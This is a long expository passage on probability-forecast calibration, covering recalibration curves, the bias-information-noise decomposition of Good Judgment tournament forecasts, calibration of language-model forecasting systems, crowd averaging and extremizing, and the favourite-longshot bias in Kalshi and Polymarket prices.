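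The small average hides a larger problem at the top of the scale. Forecasts of 100% made up 7.8% of all forecasts, but the events happened only 84% of the time. If every forecast counts equally, these account for about 1.2 of the 2.1 points. Events given 95% happened more often, 90% of the time, and no correction that preserves order can fix that reversal. A logistic curve would still put the 100% forecasts above the 95% ones, and isotonic regression would merge them. The worst of these extreme forecasts came early in a question's life, so an analyst might do better with a separate correction for early forecasts.

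### Hard and easy questions

People tend to look overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect.

Suppose a forecaster says 80% on 100 questions and 80 of the events happen, so she is perfectly calibrated. Half of the questions turn out to be hard. On those, 33 of the 50 events happened, and on the easy half 47 did. She looks 14 points overconfident on the hard questions and 14 points underconfident on the easy ones, but only because she couldn't tell in advance which were which.

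The limits of the scale add to the effect. On a yes-or-no question, confidence can't be lower than 50%. A person who knows nothing will be right half the time, so any confidence above 50% counts as overconfidence, and no answer can go below 50% to offset it. If the questions are so easy that everyone gets them right, any confidence below 100% counts as underconfidence. Random variation in people's stated probabilities, which the next section treats as noise, pushes the results in the same direction.

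A slope fitted to hard questions will therefore be too low for easy ones. Eva's correction turns 99% into 85%. If she later says 99% about events that happen 99% of the time, the correction worsens her expected Brier score on them from 0.010 to 0.028. The Good Judgment questions were hard by design, so their forecasters' calibration is more impressive than it looks. For the same reason, a correction based on those questions should be used cautiously on a list with many near-certainties.

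### Whether recalibration helps on new questions

The best-fitting recalibration curve can't do worse than the original forecasts on the questions and score used to fit it, because leaving the forecasts unchanged (a = 0 and b = 1) is one of the available corrections. A fair test therefore needs other questions.

Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, ran such a test on a forecasting system built from large language models at the investment firm Bridgewater. Ten copies of the model each search the news and give a probability for the same question. Such models tend to give forecasts too close to 50%, which a slope above 1 corrects. The paper describes cases where an event with a true chance of about 85% gets a forecast of 60%, and the researchers suspect that training on human feedback has made the models' forecasts cautious.

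They applied several corrections to the average of the ten forecasts on a set of questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark. In one version, they fitted the correction to all but one question, applied it to the question left out, and repeated this for each question. In the other, they fitted it to a different benchmark.

| Correction | Brier score, fitted to same benchmark | Brier score, fitted to another benchmark |
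|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1140 | 0.1140 |
| Logistic | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Isotonic | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
| Straight line | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |

Every correction helped on questions it hadn't been fitted to, but when fitted to a different benchmark, the logistic curve lost about half of its gain and isotonic regression lost nearly all of its gain. Isotonic regression is more flexible, which seems to have let it pick up peculiarities of the questions it was fitted to. Alur and colleagues also tried a fixed slope from earlier theoretical work, the square root of 3 (about 1.73), which turns 60% into 67% and 80% into 92%. It scored 0.1076, almost as good as the best fitted curve.

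These questions had already been resolved when the system answered them, so the researchers had to keep later news out of its searches. Any news that slipped through would have made the forecasts look more underconfident than they were, and the correction more useful than it would be on live questions. Moving a forecast away from 50% also makes it worse if it starts on the wrong side, so the gains depend on the system's forecasts usually being on the right side already.

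Comparing a corrected machine with uncorrected people mixes a difference in confidence with a difference in knowledge, so a fair ranking must correct both. Alur and colleagues found that superforecasters' predictions on the same benchmark also improved when moved further from 50%, with a best slope of 1.72. Their own system, with a slope of 1.73, still scored better than the corrected superforecasters, although Alur and colleagues describe the two as statistically indistinguishable overall.

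Recalibration has also helped the bots that enter Metaculus's forecasting tournaments. On their forecasts from the first two quarters of 2025, a logistic correction improved the Brier score by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and by 0.005 on multiple-choice ones. Both gains were statistically significant, and the first is larger than any in the table above. But the published summary doesn't explain how the correction was fitted, and Metaculus's list of its bot analyses up to May 2026 includes no separate report on it. If the correction was fitted to the same questions used to score it, the gain on new questions would probably be smaller.

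The bots have changed since then. Metaculus compares a team of the best bots with a team of professional forecasters, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The bot team scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026, when the difference was too small to distinguish from chance on 99 questions. On yes-or-no questions alone, its score went from −14.8 to −2.5. These scores don't separate better knowledge from better calibration. In either case, a correction fitted to the bots of early 2025 is fitted to systems that few people would still use. The correction needs refitting whenever a bot's underlying model changes, and each new model starts with no settled questions to fit it to.

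### Carrying a correction from geopolitics to AI

Human forecasters change more slowly, so one could learn a person's correction from hundreds of settled geopolitical questions and apply it to their forecasts about AI. This is most appealing where AI questions are few or won't settle for years. It works if the person's errors come from a general habit, such as saying 90% whenever they feel fairly sure, but not if they come from their beliefs about the subject.

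Suppose Eva also answers 20 questions about AI milestones and sorts them as well as before, with 70% of the events in her upper group happening and 30% in her lower group. But she believes that AI progresses slowly, so she gives 8% for the upper group and 2% for the lower. Her Brier score is 0.44. The correction from her geopolitical record turns 8% into 28% and 2% into 18%, which improves the score to 0.30. That is still worse than saying 50% every time. A correction fitted to the AI questions would lower it to 0.21.

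Pooling topics with different biases also affects ranking methods, making a forecaster look less knowledgeable than she is on either topic alone. Eva's ROC area is 0.70 on each topic but only 0.60 if an analyst pools all 40 questions, because her 8% on AI ranks below her 10% on geopolitics even though the AI events happened more than twice as often.

The slope is more likely to carry over than the intercept, since it is closer to a personal habit in using numbers, but the available evidence is discouraging. In figures Moore and colleagues take from Tetlock's study, experts were overconfident by more than 20 points on long-term questions in their own field, and by about 3 points on short-term questions outside it. An AI researcher's five-year forecast of the field is more like the first case. The Good Judgment questions resemble the second, since they were open for 114 days on average and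 went mostly to non-specialists.

The direction of the correction can also change. Individual forecasters in the Good Judgment tournament were slightly overconfident, while the superforecasters' pooled predictions on ForecastBench were underconfident, as crowd averages often are. But according to *Robust Recalibration of Aggregate Probability Forecasts Using Metabeliefs*, moving an average away from 50% can make calibration worse if everyone shares a mistaken starting point. For example, if a group underestimates AI progress and gives 30% to events that happen half the time, this correction would push its forecasts even lower. The paper proposes asking forecasters what they think others will say, using the answers to estimate the shared starting point, and moving the average away from that point instead of from 50%. This method needs no past record, which would suit new AI questions, but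 the evidence for it comes from experimental prediction tasks.

Metaculus reports a Brier score of 0.207 for its yes-or-no questions about AI. To find out how much recalibration would improve that score, an analyst would need the individual forecasts, and enough of them to fit a curve.

A sensible compromise is to start with the slope from the person's geopolitical record, estimate a separate intercept from their settled AI questions, and change the slope only when there is clear evidence in the AI record for a different one. Gathering that evidence may take a long time. With 20 questions like Eva's, a rough 95% range for the slope runs from about zero to 0.8. That is enough to conclude that she is overconfident, but the corrected probability for her 90% forecasts could still be anywhere from 50% to 85%.

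## The bias-information-noise model

Recalibration corrects a person's confidence, but it doesn't explain why the corrected forecasts are still wrong. The person may have seen too little of the relevant news, or may have reacted to news that had nothing to do with the outcome. In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) built a statistical model to separate these two problems from each other and from a general tendency to forecast too high or too low. They used it to work out why some groups in the Good Judgment tournament did better than others.

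### Two tosses of a coin

The paper begins with a game in which a researcher tosses a fair coin twice each round, and forecasters give the probability of two heads. The base rate is 25%, and a forecaster who always says 25% gets a Brier score of 0.1875.

Suppose Hana learns the result of the first toss. She says 0% after tails and 50% after heads, so her forecasts average 25%, as they should. Their variance and their covariance with the outcome are both 0.0625, so all the variation in her forecasts is information. She scores 0.125.

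Ivo sees the same toss but thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time. He says either 0% or 60%, which averages 30%, and the extra five points are bias.

Jun hears two results and believes both belong to the current round, but one comes from an unrelated coin. He says 100% if both are heads and 0% otherwise. His forecasts average 25%, so he has no bias, and their covariance with the outcome is 0.0625, the same as Hana's. Their variance is 0.1875, and Satopää and colleagues count the part equal to the covariance as information and the remaining 0.125 as noise. Jun scores 0.25, which is twice Hana's score and worse than saying 25% every time.

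Jun's noise makes his forecasts worse in two ways. It makes him overconfident, since two heads come up only half the time when he says 100% and one time in six when he says 0%. A client who knew his record could correct for this by reading his forecasts as 50% and 17%, which would score 0.167. That is still worse than Hana's 0.125, because the noise also weakens his discrimination. The client can't tell which of Jun's forecasts were influenced by the unrelated coin.

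### From signals to a stated probability

For real events, the model replaces the tosses with a large pool of signals, past and future, some favouring the event and some against it. The event happens if the signals add up to more than zero. Their sum, Z*, follows a normal distribution with a variance of 1 and a mean set so that the probability of a positive sum equals the base rate. For a base rate of 20%, the mean is −0.84.

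Each forecaster has an interpretation, Z, which is their own running total of the signals they have noticed. Three quantities describe how Z relates to Z*:

bias m = mean of Z − mean of Z*
information g = covariance of Z and Z*
noise d = variance of Z − g.

Bias corresponds to directional bias and can be positive or negative. Information runs from 0, for someone who knows only the base rate, to 1, for someone who foresees every outcome. Noise has a minimum of 0 and no maximum.

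The meaning of g comes from an earlier model in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014), which treated information as the share of the signal pool that a forecaster uses. The forecasters in that model had no bias or noise and disagreed only because they used different parts of the pool. Like low resolution, a low g doesn't show whether the forecaster had no access to the missing signals or ignored them.

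The same paper supplies the formula for the stated probability. Consider a forecaster with no bias or noise. Her Z already reflects the base rate, so the signals she lacks are as likely to push the total up as down, and their sum has a variance of 1 − g. The chance that Z plus the missing signals comes to more than zero is

p = Φ(Z/√(1 − g)),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. For example, Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is 84%. If g is 0.32 and Z is 0.5, she says 73%.

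The bias-information-noise model applies this formula to everyone, including people whose Z contains errors. If irrelevant news adds another 0.5 to the forecaster's Z, she says 89%.

Satopää and colleagues measure all three quantities on the scale of Z, which is unbounded, because the probability scale mixes bias with noise. For example, someone whose forecasts average 2% can't vary much below that average. The model also avoids a problem with the older lens model, which *Determinants of linear judgment* sets out in equations. The lens model treats a judgment as a weighted sum of known cues plus an error, so researchers need a list of the cues. They can make one in a laboratory, but rarely in a tournament, where the organisers see only probabilities and outcomes.

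### Why noise produces overconfidence

Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, tried to reconcile two seemingly contradictory findings. People looked underconfident when researchers compared their probabilities with known objective ones, but overconfident when researchers checked how often events happened at each stated probability. Random error in otherwise well-calibrated judgments can produce both patterns.

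Suppose Kira's private judgments are perfectly calibrated. She thinks 30%, 50% and 70% equally often, but each time she states a judgment she slips by 20 points, up or down at random. She says 90% only when she thinks 70%, so those events happen 70% of the time. She says 70% only when she thinks 50%, so those events happen half the time. Likewise, her 30% should be 50% and her 10% should be 30%. Every number she states other than 50% is too extreme, although her slips average zero and she has no habit of exaggerating. This is because an extreme forecast is more likely than a moderate one to contain an error that pushed it away from 50%.

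The timid pattern appears when researchers group events by their objective probability. If an event has a 95% chance of happening, a forecast can be at most 5 percentage points too high but up to 95 points too low, so forecasts for such events average less than 95%.

Satopää and colleagues therefore count overconfidence as noise and reserve "bias" for direction. In their model, a forecaster with no bias or noise is perfectly calibrated, and adding noise makes the forecasts too extreme. Since noise can't fall below zero, the model can't represent a forecaster who stays too close to the base rate. The language models and pooled superforecasters in the previous section, whose forecasts improved with a slope of about 1.7, therefore don't fit the model.

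Noise can also look like directional bias. Suppose the base rate is 20% and forecasters have no bias, but have the information and noise levels that Satopää and colleagues estimated for untrained people. Their average forecast would be 28%, because there is more room for errors above 20% than below it. The simple measure of directional bias would therefore be eight points too high. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) makes a similar argument about other supposed biases in probability judgment. When the researchers combined people's estimates in ways that cancel random noise, the results closely followed the rules of probability. Their noise model doesn't attempt to explain overconfidence.

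### Forecasters who know about their own noise

A forecaster who knew that her interpretation was noisy would make allowance for it. She would treat each movement in Z as partly irrelevant and give less extreme probabilities. After the best possible allowance, her forecasts would follow exactly the same pattern as those of a noise-free forecaster with information

g²/(g + d).

No one could tell the two apart from data on forecasts and outcomes, however much they had. The forecaster's usable information, g²/(g + d), is the share of the variation in Z* that a client could recover from the forecaster's Z.

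| Group | Information g | Noise d | Usable information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.32 | 1.02 | 0.08 |
| Superforecasters | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.41 |

To estimate g and d separately, Satopää and colleagues assume that forecasters are unaware of their bias and noise. They argue that because the forecasters were scored with a proper scoring rule, which rewards them for removing any error they know about, any remaining error should be unknown to them.

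The assumption is questionable because people differ in how boldly they state what they believe. Suppose Leo has information of 0.32 and no noise or bias, on questions with a base rate of 50%. He then doubles every forecast's distance from 50% on the model's scale, which turns 70% into 85%. This adds no information or randomness to his forecasts, yet fitting the model to his record would give information of 0.53 and noise of 0.35, not far from the superforecasters' figures. Bolder forecasts have a higher covariance with the outcome, which the fit attributes to extra information. It then attributes the remaining excess variance to noise. Conversely, if a superforecaster fully adjusted her forecasts for noise, her estimated information would fall from 0.60 to 0.41, although she had seen the same signals.

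Usable information avoids both problems. It stays at 0.32 for Leo and 0.41 for the superforecaster. Like the ROC area, it depends on how well forecasts track outcomes, regardless of how bold they are.

Superforecasters have about twice the information of untrained individuals but more than five times the usable information. The published figures imply that, on questions with a base rate of 50%, untrained individuals with no bias would favour the correct side 59% of the time and superforecasters with no bias 72%. Without noise, these rates would rise to 69% and 78%.

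Satopää and colleagues conclude that superforecasters owe their success more to suppressing error than to "unusually incisive readings of the news". This conclusion follows from their definitions, under which Jun is as well informed as Hana. But Hana's forecasts are more useful than Jun's even after recalibration, and most people would say that knowing which reports to ignore is part of knowing a subject.

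### Results from the Good Judgment tournament

The analysis covers yes-or-no questions that were open for at most 180 days. Satopää and colleagues worded every outcome so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo, so a positive bias means expecting too much change. Such changes happened about 20% of the time. The analysis uses the forecasts standing 30 days before settlement, and each comparison uses 87 to 191 questions that both groups answered.

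The percentages below show how much each component contributed to the second group's advantage, relative to the first group's expected score under the model.

| Groups compared | Questions | Brier scores | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained and trained individuals | 191 | 0.21, 0.19 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Untrained and trained teams | 87 | 0.18, 0.16 | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% |
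| Untrained individuals and teams | 87 | 0.22, 0.18 | 3.7% | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| Trained individuals and teams | 191 | 0.19, 0.14 | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Trained teams and superforecasters | 140 | 0.14, 0.08 | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |
| Untrained individuals and superforecasters | 140 | 0.19, 0.08 | 15.0% | 8.1% | 23.5% |

Noise made the largest contribution in every row. In the last row, it accounted for about half of the superforecasters' advantage, bias for a third and information for a sixth. Under the model, the probability that superforecasters had less noise and more information than untrained individuals is almost 100%, but the probability that they had less bias is 90%. Untrained individuals had a bias of 0.36, enough to make someone with no other information say 32% instead of 20%. The superforecasters' bias was −0.09, and its 95% range includes zero.

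The organisers designed the training to reduce biases, but it worked almost entirely by reducing noise. Satopää and colleagues suspect that it taught people to use numbers more consistently, for example by showing them that 95% means odds of 19 to 1 while 90% means only 9 to 1. This fits Moore and colleagues' finding that training mainly lowered confidence, since overconfidence counts as noise in the model.

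Working in teams did more to increase forecasters' knowledge. Among trained forecasters, information was 0.31 for individuals and 0.45 for teams, and usable information was 0.09 for individuals and 0.20 for teams. Team members could see and challenge each other's forecasts, and the organisers had warned them about groupthink.

The organisers assigned forecasters to training and teams at random, but chose superforecasters for scoring in the top 2%. Noisy forecasters rarely score that well, so superforecasters' low noise is partly a result of how they were chosen. Comparing them with other forecasters therefore can't show that grouping good forecasters together made them less noisy.

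Noise remained important when Satopää and colleagues repeated the analysis for each of the last 60 days before settlement. Differences in bias mattered more at longer horizons. In the final days, superforecasters were briefly more biased than ordinary teams, apparently because they pushed their forecasts too close to zero.

### Dividing the gain among the components

The components interact, so their contributions depend on the order in which they change. Satopää and colleagues illustrate this with forecasters who have no information and unlimited noise, on questions with a base rate of 50%. These forecasters say 0% or 100% at random and score 0.5, while perfect forecasters score 0.

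If the random forecasters get full information first, their score stays at 0.5 because the noise still overwhelms the information. Removing the noise then lowers the score to 0, so the whole improvement comes from that step. If the noise is removed first, the forecasters say 50% every time and score 0.25, and adding information then lowers the score to 0. Averaged over the two orders, removing noise lowers the score by 0.375 and adding information lowers it by 0.125.

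The three components can be changed in six possible orders. Averaging a component's contribution over all six gives its Shapley value, which economists use to divide a team's earnings among its members. The components' shares always add up to the whole gain. For untrained individuals and superforecasters, the order makes a modest difference. The increase in information lowers the expected score by about 0.016 if it comes first and 0.025 if it comes last.

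The same method can divide up a hypothetical improvement from untrained forecasting to perfect foresight. Less noise would account for 55% of the improvement, less bias for 25% and more information for 20%. Satopää and colleagues infer that reducing noise is about twice as effective as either alternative. However, nobody can have perfect foresight, because some of the signals don't yet exist when people make their forecasts. An organisation choosing between training and research would need to know what each costs and how much each could change noise, bias and information.

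### Checking the model against real scores

The table's percentages refer to the model's expected scores, which are about 0.05 higher than the actual scores. Putting the published estimates into the model's formula gives an expected score of about 0.245 for untrained individuals and 0.130 for superforecasters, compared with actual scores of 0.19 and 0.08. The model still reproduces the gap between the groups well.

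This affects the estimates of knowledge. With usable information of 0.41, superforecasters should score 0.123 even after a perfect correction for bias and noise. They got a better score, 0.08, without any correction, so 0.41 is probably too low. The comparisons between groups are more reliable than the values for any one group.

The treatment of extreme forecasts may partly explain this. The model can't handle forecasts of exactly 0% or 100%, so Satopää and colleagues changed them to 0.01% and 99.99%. On the model's scale, 0.01% becomes −3.7 and 1% becomes −2.3. Someone who rounds 1% down to 0% will get almost the same Brier score, but their forecasts will look much more variable, and the model may count the extra variation as noise.

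The actual scores alone support a more limited conclusion. Forecasting 20% on every question would have scored about 0.16, better than the untrained individuals' 0.19. Correcting their forecasts would therefore have closed at least 0.03 of the 0.11 gap. Superforecasters beat the base rate by about 0.08, which requires substantial resolution.

### The other assumptions

Assuming a normal distribution is reasonable if forecasters combine many small, independent signals, but less so if one announcement can decide a question. Satopää and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with more extreme values than a normal distribution produces, and it still recovered the true parameters fairly accurately. In another test, on 1,000 simulated sets of 100 questions, the typical error in a parameter was always below 0.14 and usually below 0.05. An error of 0.05 would hardly affect the comparison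 with superforecasters, but it could hide the effect of an hour's training.

The model also assumes that events are independent once the base rate and the forecasters' parameters are known. In the Good Judgment data, forecasts on different questions had an average correlation of 0.12, and 97% of the correlations were within the range where the model had worked well in simulations. Questions about AI often depend on the same few developments, so their correlations may fall outside that range.

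The model estimates one bias, one level of information and one level of noise for a whole group, so the forecasters within it are interchangeable. Suppose half of a group always puts AI progress 0.5 too high on the model's scale and the other half always puts it 0.5 too low. The group's bias would be zero, and their disagreement would add 0.25 to its noise, even though each member's error is predictable and a separate correction for each would remove it.

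Estimating the parameters for each person is difficult because the estimates have to be logically consistent with one another. For example, two people can't each hold more than half of all the information and have none in common. The number of such constraints grows quickly with the size of the group. Satopää and colleagues think individual estimates are possible but would need new statistical methods. For now, researchers can't use the model to tell whether a particular forecaster lacks information or is noisy.

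The estimates also vary with the questions. Untrained individuals appear in three of the comparisons, with estimated information of 0.34, 0.32 and 0.21. The lowest estimate comes from the set of 87 questions and has a 95% range of 0.08 to 0.33.

The best evidence that the parameters mean what their names suggest comes from a small experiment. People predicted the moves of computer programs playing a repeated game in which each player either cooperates or defects. Some participants saw about twice as many earlier rounds as the others. For another group, the researchers reversed several of the displayed moves at random, and for a further group they changed moves only from cooperation to defection. The model correctly detected the added information, noise and bias. None of the conditions changed how boldly people stated their beliefs, so the experiment didn't test the assumption that matters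 most for separating information from noise.

### Later uses with language models

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, applied the bias-information-noise model to AI forecasters. Satopää and Tetlock are coauthors, so this isn't an independent test. The researchers trained copies of an open language model, GPT-OSS-120B, on 7,076 settled news questions, rewarding each copy with a different proper scoring rule. They then collected five forecasts from each copy on each of 965 new questions.

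The copy trained on the Brier score scored 0.1648 and the copy trained on the logarithmic score scored 0.1653, compared with 0.1861 for the untrained model. Reduced bias was the largest estimated source of improvement for both copies. More information contributed an estimated 3.7% for the Brier-trained copy and 1.3% for the other, while less noise contributed 0.4% and 2.6%, respectively.

Turtel and colleagues repeated the training three times with each of these two rewards. The average ROC area was 0.7395 for both, so neither ranked events better. Yet under the bias-information-noise model, the probability that the Brier-trained copies had more information was above 99.9%, and they were estimated to have more noise too. Leo's exaggeration produces the same combination of more information, more noise and unchanged ranking. The Brier-trained copies also had larger calibration errors, as expected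 if they were bolder. The difference in "information" may therefore be largely a difference in confidence, although the comparison isn't exact because the ROC areas come from single forecasts and the decomposition from averages of five.

Researchers can check for noise more directly in language models by asking the same question repeatedly. Taking the median of five forecasts improved the untrained model's Brier score from 0.186 to 0.179. The improvement was 0.004 for the Brier-trained copy and 0.003 for the copy trained on the logarithmic score, which agrees with the latter's lower noise estimate. Human crowds benefit in a similar way. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. But averaging removes only the errors that differ from one forecast to the next. If a misleading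 article sways all five forecasts in the same direction, the median will contain the error, even though the bias-information-noise model still counts it as noise.

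## Crowd averages and prediction-market prices

The average of several people's forecasts is usually more accurate than the typical member's forecast, mainly because their errors partly cancel. But the average can be too close to 50% even when every member is perfectly calibrated. Prediction-market prices also combine many people's judgments, and these prices are often too close to 50% as well.

### Two forecasters with separate evidence

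Suppose Mara and Nils forecast 200 events, of which 100 happen. On each event they start from 50%, and each sees one piece of evidence that points to the right answer 70% of the time. They therefore say either 70% or 30%, and both are perfectly calibrated. Their evidence is independent, so an error in Mara's doesn't make an error in Nils's more likely.

Both pieces of evidence point to yes in 49 of the 100 events that happen (0.7 × 0.7 × 100) and in nine of the 100 that don't. So when Mara and Nils both say 70%, the event happens 49 times out of 58, or 84% of the time, but their average is still 70%. When they disagree, the evidence cancels out and the average of 50% is correct.

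| Forecast | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara or Nils alone | 0 | 0.040 | 0.210 |
| Their average | 0.012 | 0.069 | 0.193 |
| Average, with 70% read as 84% and 30% as 16% | 0 | 0.069 | 0.181 |

The average has higher resolution than either forecaster because it separates the cases where they agree from those where they don't. It also has a calibration error that neither forecaster had. Correcting that error improves the score further without adding any knowledge.

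### Extremizing and shared evidence

Extremizing means pushing an average forecast further from its starting point, which is usually 50%. A common method multiplies the logit of the average by a factor above 1, which is logistic recalibration with no intercept. A factor of 2 turns 70% into 84% and leaves 50% unchanged, so it is exactly right for Mara and Nils.

Extremizing would be wrong if the two forecasters had read the same article. The event would then happen 70% of the time when they both said 70%, and extremizing would worsen their expected Brier score from 0.210 to 0.231. The possible error grows with the size of the crowd. If ten people all say 70%, the right answer is 70% if they share one piece of evidence and 99.98% if they have ten independent pieces. The ten forecasts look the same in both cases, so choosing how much to extremize requires either a past record or some knowledge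 of where people get their information. Forecasters of AI milestones often rely on the same announcements and benchmark results, which is a reason to extremize their average less.

The right adjustment also depends on where the forecasters started. Suppose two forecasters know that milestones of a certain kind happen 20% of the time, and each sees independent evidence that raises their forecast to 30%. Their combined forecast should be 42%. Doubling the logit of their average would instead lower it to 16%, because doubling pushes a forecast away from 50%.

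Noise also pushes averages towards 50%, because errors near 0% and 100% don't cancel. Averaging on the probit scale, the unbounded scale used in the bias-information-noise model, reduces this problem. For example, the ordinary average of 70% and 99% is 84.5%, while the probit average is 92%.

### Bias, information and noise in combined forecasts

Satopää and colleagues applied the bias-information-noise model to crowds from four years of the Good Judgment tournament. They treated each way of combining forecasts as if it were another forecaster and compared its bias, information and noise with those of the individual forecasters.

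For forecasts made 30 days before settlement, averaging the probabilities of untrained individuals improved their expected Brier score by about 0.05. Reduced noise improved the score by 0.07, but increased bias and lost information together worsened it by 0.02. Dropping enough of the highest and lowest forecasts removed almost all of the added bias, as did using the probit average. When Satopää and colleagues drew random crowds of 5 to 75 people, the larger crowds gave only slightly better averages.

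Probit averaging can work only by reducing noise under the model's definitions and assumptions, so the real finding is how much it reduces noise. The model assumes that all members have the same bias and information. Information is a covariance, and the covariance of an average is the average of the members' covariances. The probit average must therefore have the same bias and information as each member, and only the noise can change.

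The Bayesian method that Satopää and colleagues tested attributes to noise any disagreement among forecasters beyond what differences in their evidence can explain. It then usually moves the probit average further from an assumed starting point (50% in this study). About half of its improvement came from less noise, and the rest from less bias and more information. With only five forecasters, it already did as well as the best simple average.

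Satopää and colleagues formed crowds of ten by mixing members of one team with people who worked alone. The more solo forecasters a crowd contained, the better the Bayesian method and the probit average did compared with the other averages. When nearly everyone came from the same team, the Bayesian method did worse than the probit average because it treated some of the remaining noise as separate evidence. Among superforecasters, who also worked in teams, the differences between methods were small and not statistically significant. Pooled superforecasts on ForecastBench, by contrast, improved with a slope of 1.72, so a slope that suits one crowd of superforecasters may not suit another.

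The study had less data on prediction markets. In the tournament's second year, the Good Judgment Project ran two markets, one for trained traders and one for untrained ones. Both reduced bias and noise and increased information, and they improved individuals' expected scores more than any of the averages or the Bayesian method. They were clearly best at drawing out information, perhaps because traders could react to one another's bids. On bias, the paper is less consistent, because its results favour markets over the Bayesian method but its discussion gives statistical methods a slight edge.

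Satopää and colleagues also tested corrections learned from past questions, scoring each question with a correction fitted to all the others. Recalibrating the probit average alone did about as well as recalibrating it and also giving extra weight to recent forecasts or more accurate people. In the full combination, recalibration accounted for most of the estimated gain in information. But some of that gain may reflect boldness rather than knowledge, as with Leo's exaggerated forecasts.

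### When a price equals the average belief

A market price can differ from the traders' average belief. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) cites a model by the economist Charles Manski in which traders ignore risk and put all their money on whichever side they think is underpriced. Suppose they have equal budgets and "Yes" costs 60 cents. A dollar buys 1/0.6 shares of "Yes" or 1/0.4 shares of "No". Every "Yes" share needs a matching "No" share, so 60% of the traders must be buying "Yes".

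The price therefore shows that 60% of traders put the chance above 60%, and little else. If the "Yes" buyers put the chance barely above 60% and the others put it at 0%, the average belief is about 36%. If the "Yes" buyers are certain and the others put the chance just under 60%, the average is about 84%.

A prediction market's price equals traders' average belief if they maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth and their beliefs are spread symmetrically. Bürgi and colleagues note that this doesn't hold for other risk preferences in the same standard family.

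Even then, the price may be a poor estimate of the probability. If Mara and Nils traded without learning anything from each other's bids, the average belief would be 70% when the available evidence justified 84%. For the price to reach 84 cents, each would have to treat the other's willingness to buy as evidence. We can test whether traders do this well enough by comparing past prices with outcomes.

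### What bends a price without any mistaken belief

Risk preferences can move a price even if everyone agrees on the probability. Suppose all traders think there is a 10% chance of an AI breakthrough that would halve their wealth. If they value money logarithmically, a dollar is worth twice as much to them after the breakthrough as without it. To insure themselves, they will bid up a contract that pays $1 if the breakthrough happens to about 18 cents, which doubles the implied odds from 1:9 to 2:9. People who enjoy a small chance of a large win can also push up the price of an unlikely outcome.

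Fees discourage trades that would correct small errors. Until April 2025, the US exchange Kalshi charged a fee of 0.07 × P × (1 − P) per contract, where P is the price in dollars. Only takers, who accept offers that makers have posted, paid it. The fee was 1.75 cents on a 50-cent contract and 0.33 cents, or nearly 7% of the price, on a 5-cent contract. In the model in Whelan's *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?*, prices match probabilities without fees, but fees on winnings generally make them differ. Equal trading fees on both sides keep them matched, although buyers of unlikely outcomes still lose a larger share of their money.

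Long contracts tie up money that could earn interest elsewhere. Suppose everyone believes an event three years away has a 5% chance and can earn 4% a year on savings. A share of "No" has an expected payout of 95 cents, which is worth 84 cents today. Nobody will pay more than that for "No", so nobody will sell "Yes" for less than 16 cents. Nobody will pay more than 4 cents for "Yes" either. An old price of 15 cents could therefore stand for months even though every trader believes the chance is 5%. This gap between 4 and 16 cents would shrink if the exchange paid interest on the money.

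Thin trading leaves the price unclear. Bürgi and colleagues describe a Kalshi contract in May 2025 on whether US consumer prices had risen by more than 0.3% in April. "Yes" was on sale for 32 cents, while the best bid and the last trade were both at 28 cents. A reader could take the probability to be 28%, 32% or the midpoint, 30%. Only $33.60 worth of "Yes" was available at 32 cents. The median contract in their data attracted $8,982 in total, which may be too little to interest professional traders.

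These forces can all contribute to the favourite–longshot bias, in which unlikely outcomes cost too much and likely ones too little, making prices underconfident. In a study cited by Bürgi and colleagues, Page and Clemen found this bias on the exchange InTrade in contracts with well over ten days left, and suggested that tied-up money could explain it. On Kalshi, however, the bias also appears in the last ten days, when traders lose negligible interest on their money.

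Bürgi and colleagues could reproduce the Kalshi pattern only by assuming that traders' average belief is pulled towards 50%. In their preferred version, the average moves 9% of the way there, so the average belief about an event with a 5% chance is about 9%. They attribute this to people overestimating small chances. But the average belief of well-calibrated people with separate evidence is pulled towards 50% in the same way, as with Mara and Nils, so the pull alone doesn't show that individual traders misjudge small chances.

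### Calibration on Kalshi and Polymarket

Bürgi and colleagues studied 46,282 Kalshi contracts on 12,403 events from 2021 to April 2025. They recorded each contract's final price and, where possible, its price at 24-hour intervals up to ten days earlier. Counting both sides of each contract gave 313,972 prices. About two-thirds were either at most 10 cents or at least 90 cents.

Their fitted line implies that a "Yes" contract costing 5 cents pays out about 3.4% of the time and one costing 95 cents about 96.5%. Prices near 50 cents are about right. An error of one and a half percentage points hardly affects a Brier score, but it is nearly a third of a 5-cent price. Contracts costing up to 10 cents lost more than 60% on average after fees, while those above 50 cents made small gains. The bias appeared on each of the last ten days and in both heavily and lightly traded contracts. It was weaker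 in early 2025 than in 2024.

*The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) analysed 588 million Polymarket trades made up to March 2026. Purchases below 10 cents lost 6.3% when each contract counted equally and 19.3% when each dollar did, although the second estimate's 95% range includes zero. Grouping related contracts into events and counting each event equally turned the loss into a 4.1% gain. Purchases at 90 cents or more made small gains under all three methods.

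Grouping contracts by event can turn an average loss into an average gain. Suppose one event has 20 contracts at 5 cents each, all of which lose, and another has a single 5-cent contract that wins. Someone who bought one share of each contract would lose about 5%. But the return is −100% on the first event and +1,900% on the second, so the average return per event is +900%.

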